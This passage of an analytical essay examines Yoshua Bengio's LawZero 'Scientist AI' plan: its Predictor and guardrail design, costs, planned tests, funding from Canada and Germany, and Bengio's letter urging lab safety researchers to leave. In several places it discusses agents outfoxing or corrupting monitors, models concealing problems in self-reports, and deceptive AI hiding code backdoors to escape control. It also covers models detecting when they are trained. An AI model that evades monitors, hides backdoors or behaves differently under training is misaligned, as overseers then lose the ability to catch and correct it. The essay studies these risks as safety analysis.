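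Bengio gives two reasons why Scientist AI could compete with ordinary models. First, its reasoning should be more reliable. Ordinary models often write out a chain of thought before they answer, but Bengio says nothing forces it to consist of real arguments, so it can be nonsense that happens to pass the tests used in training. In Scientist AI, the Predictor would check each of the Explainer's statements. Second, causes change less than appearances do. The laws of physics, for example, stay the same when the world looks different, so a model that has learned how things work should cope better with situations unlike its training data. This would be especially valuable in a guardrail, which has to judge actions that nobody foresaw during its training.

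Both reasons are plausible, but the theory paper doesn't establish the claim. Its accuracy results assume enough data and computation. They don't show that Scientist AI would outperform an ordinary model on the same budget, and generating and checking explanations also uses computing power. The paper also assumes that explanations in terms of facts, which are more compact and apply in more contexts, will tend to win out over explanations in terms of what people say. It says this premise needs empirical validation.

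The assumption matters most outside mathematics and science. Bengio said the verified statements in the training data mainly teach the Predictor the syntax for facts, and that training wouldn't work without any. The Predictor would then have to use that syntax for politics or psychology, where nearly all its data are communication acts.

Wiblin could imagine this generalizing well or "completely falling apart", with the system answering "I don't know" all the time. Bengio replied that he would want low confidence if the system really didn't know. That is reasonable for safety, but it could be ruinous for a product. If the Predictor could never put the risk of replying to an upset customer below 5%, and the guardrail's limit were 1%, the agent would never reply to one. A worse possibility is that the Predictor confidently answers a slightly different question, such as what a well-informed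 person would say.

One of the essay's objections to the 2025 plan was that researchers had spent decades trying to construct a formal language that maps onto reality, and that doing so might be impossible. This objection is weaker now because the 2026 Predictor takes statements in natural language and doesn't need a formal one, though LawZero still has to sort its data into facts and communication acts.

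Scientist AI might find buyers even if it is less capable. Wiblin suggested banks and the military, where an unreliable agent could do enormous damage, and Bengio agreed that early versions would probably go to such high-risk uses. He doubts there is really a tradeoff between capability and safety, but added that "we have to build it" to find out.

### What a guardrail would cost

The guardrail avoids many of these problems because companies could add it to the agents they already have. Its cost depends on how capable it has to be. Wiblin estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost, since someone would have to build two models, and Bengio said that was about right.

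A cheaper guardrail may be too weak. Bengio described two kinds of monitor that companies use today. One is a small neural network that predicts particular harms, and a smarter agent could find a loophole in it. The other is a full-scale language model, which also doubles the cost. He compared it to a prison guard who can be corrupted. The Scientist AI guardrail therefore has no obvious cost disadvantage against competitors that already pay for a full-scale monitor, but it could be very expensive compared with a small one.

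Bengio also said that a guardrail wouldn't need as much computing power as the agent because predicting harm is a more specialized job. This may be true in routine cases, but it is less plausible when a very capable agent proposes a plan that looks harmless, since the guardrail may need to understand the plan about as well as the agent does. Bengio agreed when Wiblin said that a much less intelligent guardrail could still be "outfoxed".

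Even so, a weaker guardrail could be worth having. As Wiblin understood it, Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor itself because it was smarter than the alternatives, although this meant trusting the model's reports about itself. A less capable monitor with different training might detect things that Mythos missed or had an incentive to conceal. *AI Safety* (2026), a September paper on safety across whole AI systems, gives Scientist AI a similar supporting role. Scientist AI would estimate risks, and other controls could then require further verification or human approval, or fall back on a safer action. A single mistake by the guardrail would then not necessarily make the whole system unsafe.

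### The planned tests

LawZero's two planned experiments should show whether its method makes models more honest without making them less capable. In one, it would train models from scratch with fewer than about 10 billion weights and compare them with similar models whose weights anyone can download. This is the cleaner of the two tests of the training method. But models that small may be too weak to deceive anyone strategically, so a good result would be weak evidence that a much more capable Predictor couldn't hide a goal.

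For the fine-tuning test, LawZero would use a larger model, perhaps one that hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers would measure deception as they fine-tuned the model further, hoping that deception would fall steadily without the model becoming less capable. These models would be closer to something a company could use.

Capability has already proved difficult to measure. According to Bengio, LawZero found that even a little fine-tuning on anything lowers most open-weight models' benchmark scores, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. If a model scores lower after Scientist AI training, the method may therefore have reduced its abilities or only weakened its fit to the benchmark. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning and comparing both copies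 on new questions.

In April, Bengio's short-term plans were to release the software that sorts the training data and to produce a small or fine-tuned guardrail. He thought the agent might take "more years than months". On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, and said these would be essential for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

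In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from a trained Predictor or from either kind of test. It did list an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers masked part of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish masking from noise. Since developers sometimes use masking during training, the researchers suggest that a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. That would support Bengio's distrust of safety tests on today's models, but it is not evidence that a Predictor would be more honest than those models or as capable.

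## Whether a small nonprofit can matter in time

Even if the Predictor works as LawZero hopes, LawZero could finish it too late, or nobody might use it. Wiblin raised this objection in the 80,000 Hours interview of April 2026. AI companies were collectively spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build the most powerful agents they could, and he imagined them dismissing Scientist AI as a nice theory that they had no time to try.

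AI companies plan to have AI systems design the next generation of AI, and Bengio is particularly worried about what happens once they do. He fears that a deceptive model could hide backdoors in code too complicated for people to read, and that later models could use them to escape control. Wiblin thought the companies would most likely automate this research fully, have the AI monitor itself, and feel reassured when it reported no problems. An independent monitor would be most valuable before that happens, but Bengio expects LawZero's first working products only in 2027, and the agent he has proposed would come later.

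### Funding after the launch

LawZero started with about US$30 million from its launch donors. According to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, the total had passed US$35 million when the Gates Foundation added a grant of undisclosed size for new benchmarks and algorithms. Bengio cited about the same figure to Wiblin in April. He also said he was negotiating with several governments and was fairly confident of reaching the hundreds of millions soon.

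In February, Canada and Germany had already signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reported that LawZero couldn't say at that stage how much money it wanted from Ottawa.

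The two governments announced their commitment on 16 September at a conference in Montreal. LawZero's release (2026) described it as "up to" C$300 million. Some coverage left out "up to", including BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) and the AFP story that BNN Bloomberg ran as *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). LawZero may therefore receive less than C$300 million.

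According to BetaKit, the money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the data center companies Hypertec and 5C. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reported that only part of the new infrastructure will be in Canada. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, presented the investment as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". Governments that want an alternative to buying AI from American companies have a reason to fund LawZero even if they aren't sure about its safety theorem.

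The C$300 million commitment is about six times what LawZero had raised from donors, but it is tiny compared with the frontier labs' resources. In January, Bloomberg Law's *Bill Gates' Breakthrough, BMW and Canada Back Lithium Refiner* (2026) equated C$15 billion with US$10.8 billion. At that rate, the commitment is worth about US$216 million. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion. That is about $185 million a day, so the commitment equals about 28 hours of Anthropic's revenue. Much of that revenue pays for serving customers, so the gap in research spending is smaller, but still enormous. Bengio told Wiblin that hundreds of millions would be "peanuts" next to what the leading companies have.

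### Getting someone else to build it

Bengio doesn't expect LawZero to build the full system. He told 80,000 Hours that an agentic Scientist AI would need about as much computing power as the best existing models, which "my little nonprofit" could not afford. Training one from scratch would cost billions. LawZero's task is to get convincing results from its planned small experiments, after which companies, governments or philanthropists would pay for the rest. By October, LawZero had a plan to secure billions more, he wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter in the AI publication Transformer.

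Wiblin compared such a demonstration to GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. It was "complete rubbish" as a product, he said, but it showed that such a model was possible and drew many people into the field. The comparison supports Bengio's belief that a weak prototype can attract money. It gives less reason to expect quick results, since more than four years passed between GPT-1 and ChatGPT.

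To deal with the shortage of time, Bengio plans for what he calls an "anytime answer". LawZero would start with a rough guardrail and develop versions with stronger guarantees if it has time. If companies added the guardrail to their existing agents and it prevented some accidents, there would be more time to develop LawZero's own agent. The first guardrail probably wouldn't satisfy all the conditions of LawZero's theorem, though Bengio thinks it would probably be fine anyway.

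This is a sensible way to plan when nobody knows the deadline. But it means the version most likely to be ready in time is also the one LawZero's mathematics supports least. LawZero would have to justify that version with test results, as with any other monitor. If companies trusted the guardrail, they might also release agents they would otherwise have held back, which would cancel some of the benefit.

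Companies would still have to want to adopt LawZero's method. Bengio thinks they take excessive risks because a company that held back a dangerous model would fall behind its competitors and become irrelevant. Each company therefore acts rationally, but the result is bad for everyone. He argues that most companies would adopt a method that was both safe and competitive out of self-interest. Wiblin added that this would depend on the cost. The argument also depends on Scientist AI being about as capable as competing models, which LawZero has not yet shown.

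Wiblin also worried that the companies were moving so frantically that they might ignore even very good results, and Bengio shared this concern. He had already said that the companies lack attention more than money, and in April he also excused them because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. That excuse no longer applied after LawZero released its theory paper in the summer. His remaining answer is outside pressure. If the public became more concerned, governments might regulate AI or make companies liable for the damage it causes, and investing in safety could then become profitable even in the short term. A working demonstration would also help, because governments could more easily require proof of safety once they knew that a safe and competitive system was possible.

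They also discussed who might take the first big risk. A leading company that moved 20% of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind if the project failed. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might be more willing to gamble, because success could put it ahead. Bengio found this plausible but preferred a coalition of governments. Countries such as Canada can't easily beat the largest American companies using the same methods, but they might do better with a different one. If it worked, they would have something to trade in international negotiations. The agreement between Canada and Germany is a small step towards such a coalition, though funding a proof of concept is a much easier decision than paying billions for a full model.

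### Patching or redesigning

Most people who work on technical AI safety try to improve the models that companies already have. Wiblin explained their reasoning with rough numbers. If the world faces a 50% chance of disaster because developers are doing many reckless things, fixing the worst of them might reduce the chance to 10%. That would still be a preposterous risk to take, but it would be 40 percentage points lower. A redesign that then eliminated the remaining risk would reduce it by only 10 more points.

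Bengio replied that the second step is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale. That is true, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, but it doesn't answer the argument. As Wiblin pointed out, the relevant measure is expected value. Cutting the risk by ten percentage points prevents the same expected number of deaths whatever the starting risk.

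A better reply is that Wiblin's numbers assume patching will work. If it might fail and leave the risk at 50%, there is more for a redesign to do:

| Chance that patching works | Average risk that patching removes | Average risk left for a redesign to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 points | 30 points |
| 20% | 8 points | 42 points |

Bengio is much closer to the bottom of this table than most safety researchers at AI companies. He thinks patching is a cat-and-mouse game that the companies may well lose, and he suspects that working at an AI company makes people too optimistic about winning it. He admitted that wanting to feel good about his own work biases him too.

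But a redesign might also fail. For Scientist AI to remove the remaining risk, the method has to work, someone has to build the system in time, and the developers of the most dangerous models have to use it. If each step had a 30% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, all three would happen about 3% of the time. If patching has a 50% chance of working, Scientist AI would then remove about 0.8 percentage points of risk on average, compared with 20 for patching.

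These figures are invented, but they show why both sides can have a point. Scientist AI does only about 4% as much as patching in total, but it would still be the better investment per dollar if it cost less than 4% as much. Bengio argues similarly that LawZero's approach costs a fraction of what the companies spend and that the world should try both. For someone choosing where to work, it also matters what one more person would add, and an extra researcher may well add more to a neglected approach than to a crowded one.

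The two approaches also overlap. LawZero's first guardrail would itself be a patch, because it would add a monitor to agents that companies trained in the usual way. It could therefore contribute to the first 40 points in Wiblin's example, even if nobody builds the full Scientist AI.

### Misuse and concentrated power

A safe Predictor would not stop people from using AI to do harm. Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that his guarantee covers what an AI does of its own accord, not what bad people do with it. The guardrail should offer some protection against ordinary users, but much less against whoever runs the system, who could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself.

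Bengio's greatest fear is that a small group could use AI to establish a worldwide dictatorship. It could use AI for surveillance, persuasion and new weapons, which would make the regime much harder to overthrow than the dictatorships of the twentieth century. He now thinks this is probably more likely than accidentally losing control of AI, partly because he thinks he has found a way to prevent such an accident. If he is right, his solution could make the threat of dictatorship more urgent, since an AI that reliably does what its operators want would be more useful to a dictator than one that might turn on them. It also matters who sets the guardrail's risk threshold, which Bengio thinks society should decide.

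Bengio's solution is political. In the simplest treaty he described, countries would agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate one another economically, politically or militarily. Rivals such as the United States and China don't trust each other, so they would need technical ways to check compliance, perhaps through changes to software or computer chips. Bengio says too few researchers are working on these methods. He would start with a group of democracies that control the most advanced AI jointly, so that a single bad government could not take over, and later extend the group to the whole world.

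Wiblin objected that ten or twenty governments could cooperate to oppress everyone else, that one member could eventually seize control, or that their leaders could take power from their own citizens. He noted that companies, unlike governments, at least don't have armies yet. Bengio replied that the treaty would need clear commitments and that he could not guarantee success. He doesn't have a complete answer to Wiblin, though shared control would at least require more people to go along with any abuse.

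Treaties are also slow. Shortly before publishing his October letter, Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents. In the letter, he recalled the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear weapons under international control, which collapsed within a year, and wrote that he didn't expect sufficient government regulation of AI in time. This makes it harder to rely on international agreements to cover what Scientist AI leaves out.

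### The appeal to lab employees

Bengio addressed the letter, published on 8 October 2026, to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He told those who truly prioritize safety that "it is time for you to leave frontier AI companies". He said he understood why they stayed, because for years he had played down warnings about AI to keep doing work he loved. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic. Coxon had described to Time an atmosphere close to resignation, in which people did their own work as safely as they could and accepted that the race would go on.

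Bengio argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with it, because a company's main aim is to make the next model easier to ship. He wrote that LawZero and similar organizations don't answer to shareholders, but they lack time and people.

The appeal could work against parts of his April plan. Bengio wanted companies to install LawZero's guardrail, and employees who care about safety are the most likely to argue for it. He had also asked the companies to run experiments that would convince the public of the risks, and credited Anthropic with doing a lot of this work. If many safety researchers left, the companies might do less of both. He conceded in the letter that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Under its hiring plans, LawZero could take only a few dozen of these researchers.

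Departures could still help if they slowed the companies down or alarmed the public. Resignations had already had some effect by mid-September. AFP reported then, in the story BNN Bloomberg carried, that fears about AI had intensified as workers left major companies warning of threats to human life.

In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Scott (2026) responded sympathetically to the letter on 4 December. Scott, who had spoken at an AI policy summit in Ottawa on 24 November, saw it as part of a wider effort to slow the release of unsafe models, which would give safer designs and regulation time to catch up. Scott also called for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would be a much larger public effort than anything Canada and Germany have promised LawZero.
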